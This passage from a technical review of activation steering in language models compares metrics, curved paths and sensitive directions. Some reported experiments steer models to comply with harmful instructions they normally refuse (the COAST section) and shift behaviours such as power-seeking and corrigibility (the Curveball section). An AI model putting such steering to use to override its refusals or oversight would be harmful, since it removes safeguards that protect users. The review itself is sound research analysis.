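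A more basic limitation is that $G$ measures only the effect on the next token. The steered activation also affects later tokens through attention. In the vision-language experiments of Jana and colleagues, much of the benefit of steering seemed to come from this later effect. A perturbation could change the following paragraph without changing the next token, and its size under $G$ would be close to zero.

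Entesari and colleagues extend the measure to a whole response by summing it over all token positions. They average each position's matrix over text that the unsteered model writes. For small perturbations, the gradient of this sum matches the gradient of the KL divergence between whole responses, with an error that grows with the square of the perturbation's length. Their method had the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task. But they steer after the last attention layer, where a perturbation can affect later tokens only by changing which token the model outputs. Their result doesn't cover the effects that a perturbation at an earlier layer would have through attention.

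### Protecting the features in an activation

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* measures cost inside the activation instead of at the output. Its method, COAST, treats an activation as a combination of many features, each with its own direction $f$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the strength of a feature by $f \cdot \delta$, so the average squared change over all features is

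$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f \cdot \delta)^2\right] = \delta^\top \Sigma\,\delta, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[ff^\top]$$

Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so COAST uses the activations themselves. It scales each activation $h$ to length 1, then averages $hh^\top$ over 100,000 tokens of web text to get the second-moment matrix. Frequent or strong features contribute more to this matrix, so COAST penalizes perturbations along their directions more heavily.

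COAST searches for the activation with the lowest $\delta^\top\Sigma\delta$ among those that have the original length and a chosen cosine with the target direction. It first rotates the activation straight toward the target, a method known as Slerp, and then takes one gradient step to lower $\delta^\top\Sigma\delta$.

The researchers tested whether this predicted damage matches real damage by steering Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct at various strengths, using both COAST and ordinary vector addition. On each of six benchmarks, the correlation between predicted damage and accuracy was below −0.9. This is weak evidence for the weighting, because steering harder both raises the predicted damage and lowers accuracy. Almost anything that grows with strength, including Euclidean length, would correlate with accuracy in these data. To support the weighting, a test would have to show that $\delta^\top\Sigma\delta$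 predicts accuracy better than length does.

In the main experiments, the researchers steered four models to comply with harmful instructions that the models would normally refuse. At the same rate of compliance, models steered with COAST were up to 20% more accurate on the benchmarks than models steered with vector addition. COAST also raised the compliance rate by up to 30% over Angular Steering, which rotates activations within a fixed plane. COAST and Angular Steering differ in more than the weighting, however, because Angular Steering used one direction throughout the model and COAST used a separate direction at each site.

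Slerp is a much better control, because COAST reduces to it when $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity. Averaged over steering strengths, the two were nearly tied:

| Model | Compliance, Slerp | Compliance, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
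| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

Most of COAST's advantage over vector addition therefore seems to come from features it shares with Slerp, such as keeping the activation's length fixed, rather than from the weighting. The weighting may add little partly because COAST takes only one gradient step. At the step size used, that step removes at most about 60% of the change along the most heavily weighted direction, and about 0.6% along a direction with a hundredth of that weight. Optimizing further might make the methods differ more.

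Keeping the length fixed isn't always best, though. The 1.8-fold drop in perplexity from stretching, mentioned earlier, came at the strongest setting that Aparin and Gaintseva tried, a cosine of 0.7 with the concept. The table shows how many times higher perplexity was than without steering at each setting:

| Cosine with the concept | Original length | 20% longer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
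| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

Stretching the activation helps a lot only where steering has already done severe damage. Steering to a cosine of 0.3 improved the target tasks by 6.0 percentage points on average, compared with 6.7 at 0.5, and at 0.3 the activation's length made almost no difference. The evidence against minimizing the perturbation's length therefore comes mainly from steering strengths that few people would want to use.

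Very similar vectors of nearly equal length can also differ greatly in sensitivity. Azizi and colleagues removed the part of each steering vector that lay in the directions where a loss measuring the target behavior curved most sharply. This typically shortened the vector by less than 3% but cut the curvature along it by a median factor of four.

### Is a direction of high natural variation cheap or expensive?

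COAST makes it expensive to move in directions where natural activations are large. Another popular measure, the Mahalanobis distance, does nearly the opposite. Its square is

$$d^2 = (x - \mu)^\top C^{-1} (x - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of a set of activations and $C$ is their covariance matrix. Because the formula uses the inverse of $C$, moving a given distance counts for less in a direction where the activations already vary widely.

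Suppose natural activations have mean zero, with variance 100 along the first direction and 1 along the second. We start from the mean, ignore COAST's fixed length, and again require a readout change of 1 with $q = (1, 1)$. COAST's weighting gives $(0.01, 0.99)$, and the Mahalanobis distance gives $(0.99, 0.01)$. These perturbations are based on the same data and have equal length, but they are almost at right angles.

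The two measures penalize different changes. Suppose the first direction encodes the language of the text. French and English activations are both common, so an activation moved from one to the other still looks normal, and its Mahalanobis distance barely changes. But the model might then continue an English text in French. COAST's weighting discourages this because it preserves the information in this particular activation.

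A direction in which activations are always small carries little of that information, so COAST allows large movements along it. Such movements may produce an activation unlike any the later layers have received. To guard against this, Vogels and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance to limit steering strength. For each activation, they choose the largest strength that keeps it within a fixed distance of the target behavior's mean, set so that 95% of the examples of that behavior fall within it. Their steering direction is still an ordinary difference of means.

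COAST also measures movement away from the current activation, so leaving it unchanged always gives a penalty of zero, while a perturbation toward $\mu$ reduces the Mahalanobis distance. COAST doesn't subtract the mean before computing its matrix, so if every activation has the same large component in some direction, it heavily penalizes movement in that direction even though that component doesn't distinguish one text from another.

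An experiment by Aparin and Gaintseva helps to decide between the weightings. They rotated activations toward a concept by the shortest route, then rotated the result sideways by 0.2 radians, or about 11°. The sideways rotation didn't change the activation's length or its cosine with the concept, and by geometry the total perturbation was equally long whichever sideways direction they chose. Rotating in random directions raised perplexity by 15% to 21%, while rotating in directions of high natural variation raised it by 32% to 43%.

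This result favors COAST's weighting, and it shows that equally long perturbations with the same effect on the readout can do different amounts of damage. But the averages include only two directions of each kind. The shortest route had the lowest perplexity of those tried in nearly every case, which supports minimizing length. This finding doesn't contradict *FishBack*, which chose the sideways movement specifically to reduce the effect on the output.

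Xenos and colleagues also avoid some directions of natural variation. They remove the parts of a steering vector that lie in directions where examples of other concepts vary more than examples of the target concept. Their method is more selective than COAST because it doesn't penalize a direction for variation within the target concept.

$G$ removes the need to choose between the two rules because it doesn't use natural variation as a proxy for harm. It measures a step along a high-variation direction by how much the step changes the next-token prediction. That seems the better principle for someone who mainly wants to preserve the output. But $G$ doesn't protect against unfamiliar activations, so a Mahalanobis limit could still be useful alongside it.

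### Directions that look free

A metric with very small eigenvalues creates the opposite problem to the minimum-norm rule. It treats some directions as nearly free, so the cheapest perturbation can be enormous. Take

$$q = (1,\; 0.001), \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10^{-8} \end{pmatrix}$$

This $G$ has a condition number of 100 million, close to GPT-2 Small's at layer 3. The second entry has very little effect on the readout but even less on the predicted cost. The formula's perturbation for changing the readout by 1 moves about 990 units along the second entry, with a predicted cost of 0.005. The shortest perturbation that makes the same change has length 1 and a predicted cost of 0.5.

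A perturbation 990 times longer than necessary is unlikely to behave as predicted, because $G$ describes only small changes. The softmax alone is enough to make the prediction wrong. Suppose a perturbation raises the score of a single token that has a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the score rises by 1, the estimated KL divergence from the unsteered prediction to the steered one is 0.00005. If it rises by 10, the estimate is 0.005, but the actual divergence is 1.16 and the token's probability increases to 69%.

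The usual remedy is regularization, which here means replacing $G$ with $G + \alpha I$ for some positive number $\alpha$. The quantity to minimize becomes

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\lVert \delta \rVert^2$$

The added term is the squared Euclidean length, and $\alpha$ sets its price. In the example:

| $\alpha$ | Length of the perturbation | Predicted cost under $G$ |
|---|---|---|
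| 0 | 990 | 0.005 |
| 0.00001 | 91 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 1.005 | 0.50 |

As $\alpha$ grows, the answer approaches the minimum-norm solution.

*FishBack* sets $\alpha$ to the median of the positive eigenvalues of $G$. At least half of those eigenvalues are therefore no larger than $\alpha$, and adding $\alpha$ to them gives values between $\alpha$ and $2\alpha$. Along the corresponding eigenvectors, the regularized measure is proportional to squared Euclidean length to within a factor of two.

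Even with regularization, some steps were too long. At layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, the regularized direction typically had a cosine of 0.13 with $q$, so a step had to be nearly eight times as long as the shortest one. The paper describes such steps as impractically large, and fixing the component along $q$ at 30% reduces the factor to 3.3. The method therefore takes length into account twice, through $\alpha$ and through this fixed share.

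COAST instead limits length by keeping the steered activation at its original length, so the perturbation can never be more than twice that length, however small the penalty on its direction. COAST also suggests adding a Euclidean term when $\Sigma$ has low rank, because otherwise the penalty is flat along some directions and the optimization may converge slowly.

The Mahalanobis distance has the opposite problem. If the sampled activations never varied in some direction, their variance there is zero, and any movement in that direction has infinite length. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) computes a covariance matrix at each layer from 600 activations and adds $10^{-3}I$ before inverting it. The paper uses the result to compare directions rather than to steer, but the same problem arises. Six hundred activations can vary in at most 599 dimensions,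 far fewer than the 4,096 of a model like Llama 3.1 8B. In the remaining dimensions, the regularized covariance is just the added constant, so the distance there is Euclidean length multiplied by a constant.

A fixed constant also has a different effect at different layers, because activation norms grow through the model. Tying $\alpha$ to the eigenvalues, as *FishBack* does, avoids this. Vogels and colleagues instead keep only the main directions of variation before computing the covariance. That makes the matrix easier to invert, but movement in the discarded directions no longer adds to the measured length.

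There is a principled reason to keep a limit on length, beyond making the matrices easier to invert. For steering just before the token scores, Entesari and colleagues prove that

$$D_{\text{KL}} \le \tfrac12\,\sigma^2\,\lVert \delta \rVert^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the largest singular value of the matrix that turns activations into scores. A short enough perturbation is therefore guaranteed to change the next-token prediction very little, whatever its direction. A low Fisher cost carries no such guarantee, as the rare token shows. The bound can be extremely loose, which is why length is a poor way to choose between directions, but it works as a safety limit.

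How tight the size limit needs to be depends on what the metric is used for. *FishBack* tested steps in a small artificial model where the true optimum could be computed. The steps were typically 80 to 1,200 times longer than the size at which the paper's theory guarantees an accurate cost, but the direction computed from $G$ still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with the best direction. So $G$, like the Jacobian, can be a good guide to a perturbation's direction even at sizes where its cost estimate is unreliable.

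## Does the shortest change keep activations where the model normally operates?

A short perturbation keeps an activation close to where it started, but can still move it outside the range of activations the model produces without steering. Suppose these natural activations all lie on a circle of radius 1. The shortest path between two opposite points is a straight line of length 2 through the center, where there are no natural activations. A path that stays on the circle has a length of about 3.14.

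The minimum-norm rule can move an activation off the circle in a single step. Suppose the activation is $(0, 1)$, the readout is the first number and its target is 0.6. The rule adds $(0.6, 0)$, which gives $(0.6, 1)$, a point 0.17 outside the circle. The point $(0.6, 0.8)$ has the same readout and lies on the circle. Reaching it takes a perturbation of norm 0.63, which is 5% longer than the minimum.

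Researchers call a curved line or surface like this a manifold. Language models arrange some concepts in loops, so the circle is a fairly realistic example.

### Straight and curved paths between weekdays

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues compared straight and curved paths through the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They used simple questions, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", whose answers are weekdays, months, letters or ages. They took the last token's activation at layer 28 and reduced it to 64 principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Then they averaged the activations for each answer and drew a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through the averages. The curve is a closed loop for weekdays and months and is open for letters and ages.

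They also fitted a curve to the model's natural outputs. For each answer, they averaged the probabilities of all the possible answers, grouping all other tokens into one extra category, and drew a curve through the square roots of those averages. Distances along the activation curve closely matched distances along this output curve, with a correlation of 0.89 for months and at least 0.99 for the other tasks. Straight-line distances between activations matched the output distances less well, with correlations from 0.36 for ages to 0.89 for weekdays.

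Steering replaced the last token's activation with each of 50 points along either a curve or a straight line from one answer's average activation to another's, and the outputs were averaged over 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single answer.

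They measured how unnatural each output $p$ was by its distance from the nearest point $q$ on the output curve:

$$d(p, q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

Identical distributions have a distance of zero. The table gives the total over the 50 points.

| Task | Straight path | Curved path | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 2.7 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 2.9 |
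| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 2.6 |

The straight path was about 2.8 times as unnatural on average, but the absolute distances vary a lot. For weekdays, a total distance of 0.93 over 50 points averages 0.019 per point, which corresponds to a sum of about 0.98 in the formula, where 1 means identical. Most weekday outputs on the straight path must therefore have been close to natural ones, even if those in the middle were worse. For ages, the same calculation gives sums of 0.76 on the straight path and 0.90 on the curved one.

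Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the whole activation on the straight path, but only the 64 components on the curved path, where they kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. This difference could confound the comparison, but it probably explains little of the gap. The weekday task had 49 prompts and the letter task had 48. Activations from 49 prompts can differ from one another in at most 48 directions, so 64 components capture all the differences between them on both tasks. The curve's advantage was about as large on those tasks as on ages, which had 909 prompts.

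### What the result means for the shortest perturbation

The straight and curved paths begin and end at the same average activations, and later layers receive only a single activation, not the whole path. Someone who wants to change the answer from Monday to Thursday can therefore add the full difference between the two averages, which is the shortest perturbation that gets there, and land on the natural curve. The experiment counts against straight steering only at intermediate strengths, but this matters in practice because researchers usually choose a strength by trial and error, without knowing where the next natural activation lies.

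The curved path is also the shortest one under a different measure of length. Wurgaft and colleagues describe a metric in which a step counts as longer where natural activations are rare. Suppose the circle has radius 1, and distances are multiplied by $c$ inside it but unchanged along it. The straight line between opposite points then has length $2c$ and the arc has length 3.14, so the arc is shorter whenever $c$ is above 1.57. They also describe a metric, closely related to the pullback Fisher metric, that measures a step by its effect on the output. Their results are therefore evidence against minimizing Euclidean length, but they leave open minimizing some other length.

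Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose 20 points along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce those outputs, starting from the straight path. The search bent the path toward the activation curve. On a scale where 1 means that the path lies on the curve, the results were:

| Task | Path found by the search | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
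| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

For every task except weekdays, Wurgaft and colleagues added a small penalty that kept each activation's norm close to the norms at the two ends, to keep the search from taking a shortcut through activations with large norms. The penalty may itself favor a curve over a line through the middle, but the weekday search found the curve without it. The need for this penalty suggests that some unnatural activations also produce natural outputs, so a natural output doesn't prove that the activation is natural.

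These tasks suit curved steering unusually well because their answers have a known order and the next token shows the concept directly. Wurgaft and colleagues don't test whether refusal or sycophancy has a similar geometry, and leave that question for later work.

### When does curvature matter?

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tried curved paths on behaviors with no obvious order, such as power-seeking. They used kernel PCA to describe each activation with 20 numbers, which can depend on products of the activation's entries as well as on the entries themselves. Their method moves the activation in a straight line through this 20-dimensional space, toward the examples that show the behavior, and then converts the result back. The straight line usually becomes a curve in the original activation space.

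The first experiment used artificial data, with two groups of points on patches of a sphere of radius $10/\kappa$. Straight and curved steering did about equally well when $\kappa$ was below 2. When $\kappa$ was above about 8, straight steering pushed points far from the data, but curved steering did not. At any given curvature, the gap between the two methods also widened as the steering strength increased, so the gap depends on the length of the push relative to the sphere's radius.

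Curveball had a built-in advantage in this test. It converted back to the original space by taking a weighted average of the data points, which can't lie beyond those points however strong the steering. A straight method with a cap on its strength might also have avoided much of the damage.

The results from language models were mixed. The table shows the increase in each behavior in Llama 3.2 1B, in percentage points for the first four rows and in points on a 100-point scale for the rest. The last column shows the correlation between the size of Curveball's push and an activation's distance from its matching example of the behavior.

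| Behavior | Straight | Curveball | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 0.43 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 0.38 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | −0.42 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 0.09 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 0.06 |
| Humor | 54.9 | 28.2 | 0.00 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 0.14 |

Curveball won clearly on only three behaviors, the ones where it pushed harder on activations that had further to move. Eight behaviors are too few to be sure, but this suggests that much of the benefit came from adjusting the strength to each activation, which doesn't require a curve. In Phi 3.5 mini, Curveball did better on six of the eight behaviors, tied on excitement and did worse on humor. It won by the most on corrigibility, 93 points to 2.

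These scores measure how far the behavior moved, not fluency or general ability, so they can't show that curved steering does less damage. Raval and colleagues also report that activation spaces are strongly distorted, based on finding that the shortest curved route between two activations was often much longer than the straight one. But they measured the curved route in the units of the original activations and the straight one in the units of a compressed code. If the compression shrank all distances, a perfectly flat space would give the same result.

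### Is damage the same thing as leaving the natural region?

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, propose that it mostly is. They start by separating two effects of steering. Preference is how strongly the model favors one of two opposite answers, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. Utility is whether it gives a sensible answer at all. If $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the probabilities of the two answers, then

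$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P_+}{P_-}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P_+ + P_-}{1 - P_+ - P_-}$$

Suppose steering lowers the probability of the positive review from 0.06 to 0.009 and that of the negative review from 0.02 to 0.001. Preference rises from 1.1 to 2.2 because the positive review was three times as likely as the negative one and is now nine times as likely. Utility falls from −2.4 to −4.6 because the model is less likely to write either review. A weakness of utility is that it depends on these two specific texts, so it also falls if steering makes the model write a different review that is just as good.

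In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, preference rose in proportion to steering strength, then leveled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined on both sides. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed weights instead of activations.

They explain both curves with a single quantity $D(m)$, the validity of the activation at strength $m$:

$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

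Here $m_0$ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the natural region, and $L$ and $p$ set how quickly validity, $D(m)$, falls as the strength moves away from $m_0$. Preference is $(\alpha m + \beta)D(m)$ plus a constant, and utility is a multiple of $D(m)$ plus a constant. With $m_0 = 0$, $L = 25$, $p = 1$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, validity is 0.96 at a strength of 1, 0.5 at 5 and 0.2 at 10. The gain in preference is 0.96, 2.5 and 2.0, so raising the strength from 5 to 10 reduces the intended effect as well as utility.

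The formula doesn't require $m_0$ to be zero. A chord meets the circle only at its two ends, so a longer perturbation can land on a more natural activation than a shorter one in the same direction.

The formulas fit the data very well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.94 to 0.99 for preference and 0.98 to 0.99 for utility across seven combinations of intervention and training method in each model. But the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers, because $m_0$, $L$ and $p$ take separate values for positive and negative strengths, and that much freedom makes a smooth curve easy to fit. More importantly, Xu and colleagues did not measure how far any activation was from the natural region. They inferred $D$ from the strength, so a theory in which damage simply grows with the length of the perturbation would fit the same curves.

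To separate the two theories, we would need perturbations of equal length that end at different distances from natural activations. The sideways rotations that Aparin and Gaintseva tested come close to this. Rotations in directions where natural activations vary widely should look more normal, but they raised perplexity more than random rotations did, which goes against the theory that damage comes from leaving the natural region. Leaving that region may well cause damage, but so can moving to a natural activation that belongs to a different text.

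Xu and colleagues also designed SPLIT, a way to train steering vectors that rewards a higher preference while keeping both answers likely. In Gemma, it scored 1.65 out of 2 on a combination of concept, instruction-following and fluency, while a difference of means scored 1.06. SPLIT doesn't measure closeness to natural activations either, so its success is better evidence for separating preference from utility than for the geometric explanation.

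### Choosing the strength from natural data

Vogels and colleagues do measure closeness. Their method, In-Distribution Steering, uses the largest strength that keeps the activation within the target behavior's normal range, which is almost the reverse of choosing the smallest change. Suppose that range is a disc of radius 2 around the origin, the activation is $(-5, 1)$ and the steering direction is $(1, 0)$. The smallest push that reaches the disc is 3.27, but the method uses 6.73, which moves the activation to the far edge. If the activation were $(-5, 3)$, the line would miss the disc, and the method would use a push of 5, which reaches the point on the line closest to the disc.

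The squared Mahalanobis distance is quadratic in the steering strength, so a formula gives the strength for each token without a search. The method steers only at layers where the steering vector separates examples with and without the behavior reasonably well (an F1 score above 0.7).

Vogels and colleagues compared it with other methods, including MERA, which sets its strength using the minimum-norm formula. Both methods used a difference of means as the steering vector in these tests, so the comparison is mainly about strength. The table shows their results on open-ended text, averaged over six models. A positive score is the share of unwanted responses that steering corrected, and a negative score is the share of good responses that it spoiled.

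| Method | Refusal: score | Refusal: perplexity | Two other tasks: score | Two other tasks: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.86 | 5.8 | 0.39 | 4.2 |
| Minimum-norm formula | −0.22 | 14.5 | 0.38 | 4.2 |
| Fixed strength of 1 | 0.84 | 5.1 | 0.05 | 3.9 |

Outside the refusal task, the minimum-norm formula did as well as In-Distribution Steering. On refusal its output collapsed, and one response consisted of fragments of the word "amphetamines" and the word "here". The likely reason is its target, which Vogels and colleagues had calibrated on a dataset of spam messages. The formula finds the smallest change that reaches its target, but the result will be unnatural if the target is. In Gemma 2 2B, the formula's average strength on refusal was 0.28, compared with 0.12 for In-Distribution Steering. On a task about short-sighted rewards, In-Distribution Steering was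 stronger, at 0.33 against 0.28, with about the same perplexity.

The fixed strength nearly matched In-Distribution Steering on refusal and had lower perplexity, but it barely worked on other tasks. The main benefit of using natural data seems to be that one setting works across tasks.

But "in distribution" has a limited meaning here. The method checks only the directions that account for about 40% of the variance. It estimates the normal range from the last tokens of prompts, but also steers the tokens the model generates. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, a looser limit slightly improved steering, so the 95% cutoff doesn't mark a sharp boundary.

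### Deciding whether to steer at all

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) introduces COBRAS, a method that adjusts steering to where the activation starts. COBRAS treats activations as points on a sphere. In each of several small steps, it moves the activation toward nearby examples of the desired behavior and away from nearby examples of the undesired one, and at the end it restores the activation's original norm. It weights the examples using a Schrödinger bridge, a model of the most likely way for randomly moving points to get from one group to the other. It also steers less when an activation already points toward the desired behavior.

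Before steering, the method scores how close the prompt's activation is to the examples and ranks it against a set of reference prompts. If a fraction $r$ of the reference prompts are closer to the examples, it multiplies the strength by

$$g = \min\left(1, \frac{1 - r}{1 - p}\right)$$

With $p = 0.7$, a prompt at $r = 0.5$ gets full strength, one at 0.85 gets half, and one further away than every reference prompt gets none.

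Dalili and colleagues fitted the method to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and then tested other abilities. In Llama 3.1 8B, the results depended on $p$:

| Setting | TruthfulQA | Natural Questions (trivia) | GSM8K (arithmetic) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0% | 67.1% | 48.7% | 61.6% |
| $p = 0.6$ | 62.1% | 66.9% | 49.7% | 61.6% |
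| $p = 0.7$ | 63.6% | 65.6% | 49.5% | 61.6% |
| $p = 0.9$ | 66.3% | 60.3% | 43.6% | 61.6% |

The MMLU score didn't change because, at least at $p = 0.7$, the method hardly steered those prompts. The average multiplier at this setting was 0.0% on MMLU and 7.3% on GSM8K, compared with 49.9% on Natural Questions. Some of this difference comes from the prompt format, since MMLU and GSM8K include worked examples and the trivia questions reuse TruthfulQA's instructions. A GSM8K question in TruthfulQA's format might get much stronger steering.

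Without this check, COBRAS scored 68.1% on TruthfulQA, the highest of the eight steering methods tested on Llama. The next best scored 63.5%. COBRAS's best truthfulness score and its best record on other tasks therefore come from different settings. On the other three models, it beat the next best method by between 0.3 and 1.2 points.

Dalili and colleagues also added a simpler check to three other steering methods, based on the distance to the 32nd nearest undesired example. GSM8K and MMLU accuracy returned nearly to unsteered levels for all of them, including ordinary contrastive activation addition. The check lowered TruthfulQA scores by 1.8 to 4.5 points across the four methods, including COBRAS. Choosing when to leave an activation unchanged therefore seems to protect other abilities more than the shape of the path does. The sphere may still help, since replacing it with Euclidean geometry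 made COBRAS worse on TruthfulQA and other tasks.

### How much does a small norm guarantee?

If an activation starts out natural, a perturbation of norm $\delta$ leaves it within $\delta$ of a natural activation. Whether that is far depends on how widely natural activations vary in the direction of the perturbation.

Activation norms give a rough idea of the difference between keeping a perturbation small and keeping activations normal. In four models, Dalili and colleagues found that the norms of natural activations at a given layer had a standard deviation of 2.5% to 7.3% of their mean. For an activation of average norm, a perturbation in the same direction therefore changes the norm by one standard deviation when it is 2.5% to 7.3% as long as the activation. A perturbation at right angles to the activation multiplies the norm by $\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation's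 length relative to the activation's, so it has to reach 22% to 39% to have the same effect. One perturbation can thus be five to nine times as long as another and leave the activation's norm equally close to the average.

Similar arithmetic applies to the curves that concepts follow. A straight push of length $\delta$, tangent to a circle of radius $R$, ends about $\delta^2/2R$ away from the circle when $\delta$ is small. If the push is a tenth of the radius, it ends 0.5% of the radius away, so a straight path is almost as good as a curved one. If the push is as long as the radius, it ends 41% of the radius away.

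A small perturbation norm is good evidence that an activation has stayed in distribution when the norm is small compared with both the natural spread in that direction and the radius of any curve the concept follows. Neither comparison can be made from the relative norm alone. Later layers may also pull a slightly displaced activation back into a basin, which would make small departures matter less than the geometry suggests. A more direct test is to compare the steered activation's distance from its nearest natural neighbors with the usual distance between natural neighbors. A long perturbation can pass this test even when a shorter one fails.

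## Do the smallest perturbations exploit fragile directions?

The smallest perturbations can exploit fragile directions because the minimum-norm rule pushes in the direction with the highest gain, whether or not the model normally uses that direction.

Attackers find adversarial examples for image classifiers in much the same way, by searching for the smallest change to the pixels that makes the classifier give a wrong label. The change is often too faint for people to see. The classifier's output depends on thousands of pixels, so tiny changes to each of them can add up to a large change in the output.

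Activations also have thousands of entries. A step in a random direction typically changes a linear readout of $n$ numbers by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ as much as an equally long step in the best direction. With 4,096 numbers, the best direction is about 64 times as effective as a random one. This is true of any linear readout, even one fitted to noise, so finding a very short perturbation that changes the readout is no evidence that the readout tracks a concept.

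A direction may be sensitive because it carries a concept that later layers use, such as refusal, or it may be fragile, with an effect specific to one prompt or readout. Evidence indicates that concept directions tend to be more sensitive than others, but not by enough to identify them by sensitivity alone. A search for the shortest perturbation may therefore find a fragile direction instead of a concept.

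### Are models more sensitive to concepts?

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who found activation plateaus in six models, designed their study to answer a version of this question. They started from the theory that models represent more concepts than an activation has dimensions. The concepts' directions must therefore overlap, so each active concept produces a little noise along the others. A model that computes with such concepts needs to respond to the active ones and suppress the noise. It should then be more sensitive to a push along one concept than to a comparable push spread over two. They call this feature-specific error correction.

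To test it, they rotated an activation at an early layer toward a chosen direction, keeping its norm fixed, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. They recorded the angle at which this movement passed a threshold. Then they repeated the measurement for mixtures of two directions. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sines of the angles needed for the two directions alone, and $s$ is the sine of the angle needed for a mixture, the results fit the curve

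$$\left(\frac{s\cos\varphi}{s_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{s\sin\varphi}{s_2}\right)^p = 1$$

where $\varphi$ sets the proportions of the mixture and $p$ is the exponent to be estimated.

With $p = 2$ the curve is an ellipse, and neither direction is special compared with its mixtures. With $p$ above 2, mixtures need a harder push. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture needs $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times the push that either needs alone. This converts the exponents from Gemma 2 9B into something easier to picture:

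| Directions | Median exponent | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (differences of means) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Random | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Differences between unrelated activations | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 1.97 | −0.5% |

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. MELBO searches for directions with a large effect on later layers.

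The contrastive result held in five other models and when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold and the response measure. As they rotated contrastive directions toward random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The MELBO result is less certain because the 95% confidence interval for its mean exponent runs from 2.01 to 2.42.

An exponent above 2 matters in theory because a quadratic measure ($p = 2$), like the pullback Fisher metric, can't make more directions special than the activation has dimensions. But the measured effect is small. If each of two concepts alone breaks the plateau at 30°, an exponent of 2.3 means an even mixture breaks it at about 31.5°.

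The effect might be larger for the model's true concepts, which researchers can only approximate. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the features themselves, and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions that had a cosine of about 0.8 with them. Even with an exponent of 3.4, a mixture would need only 15% more push.

Differences between individual directions are much bigger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention in a footnote that the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as responsive as the least, measured by KL divergence. If divergence grows with the square of the push, the least responsive directions need a push about eight times as long to produce the same divergence. The exponent excludes these differences by design, because it compares each mixture with the push its own two directions need. But they would affect a search for the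 shortest perturbation, and could easily outweigh a 5% preference for concepts over mixtures.

The exponent alone doesn't identify concepts either. A search for directions with a high exponent, in preliminary experiments, turned up some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

### Earlier tests and the argument over baselines

The first evidence came from comparing steering vectors with random ones. In 2023, Turner and colleagues made an anger vector by subtracting GPT-2 XL's activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger". They also added random vectors to the model's activations. Random vectors with the same norm as the unscaled anger vector had little visible effect on the text. At ten times that norm, they changed the text noticeably, but it stayed coherent.

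Across dozens of prompts, the random vectors changed the next-token probabilities more in total than the anger vector did, though the anger vector's effect was more focused. The anger vector also needed a norm nearly ten times that of the activations to work well. In this case, at least, the model wasn't especially sensitive to a meaningful direction.

In early work on GPT-2 Small, Heimersheim and Mendel found that pushing one real activation toward another changed the output sooner than pushing it toward an artificial one. The choice of baseline explained part of this result. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pointed out that a push from $x$ toward $y$ is a push along $y - x$, which removes the original activation as well as adding a new one. This makes it an unfair comparison for directions that only add something.

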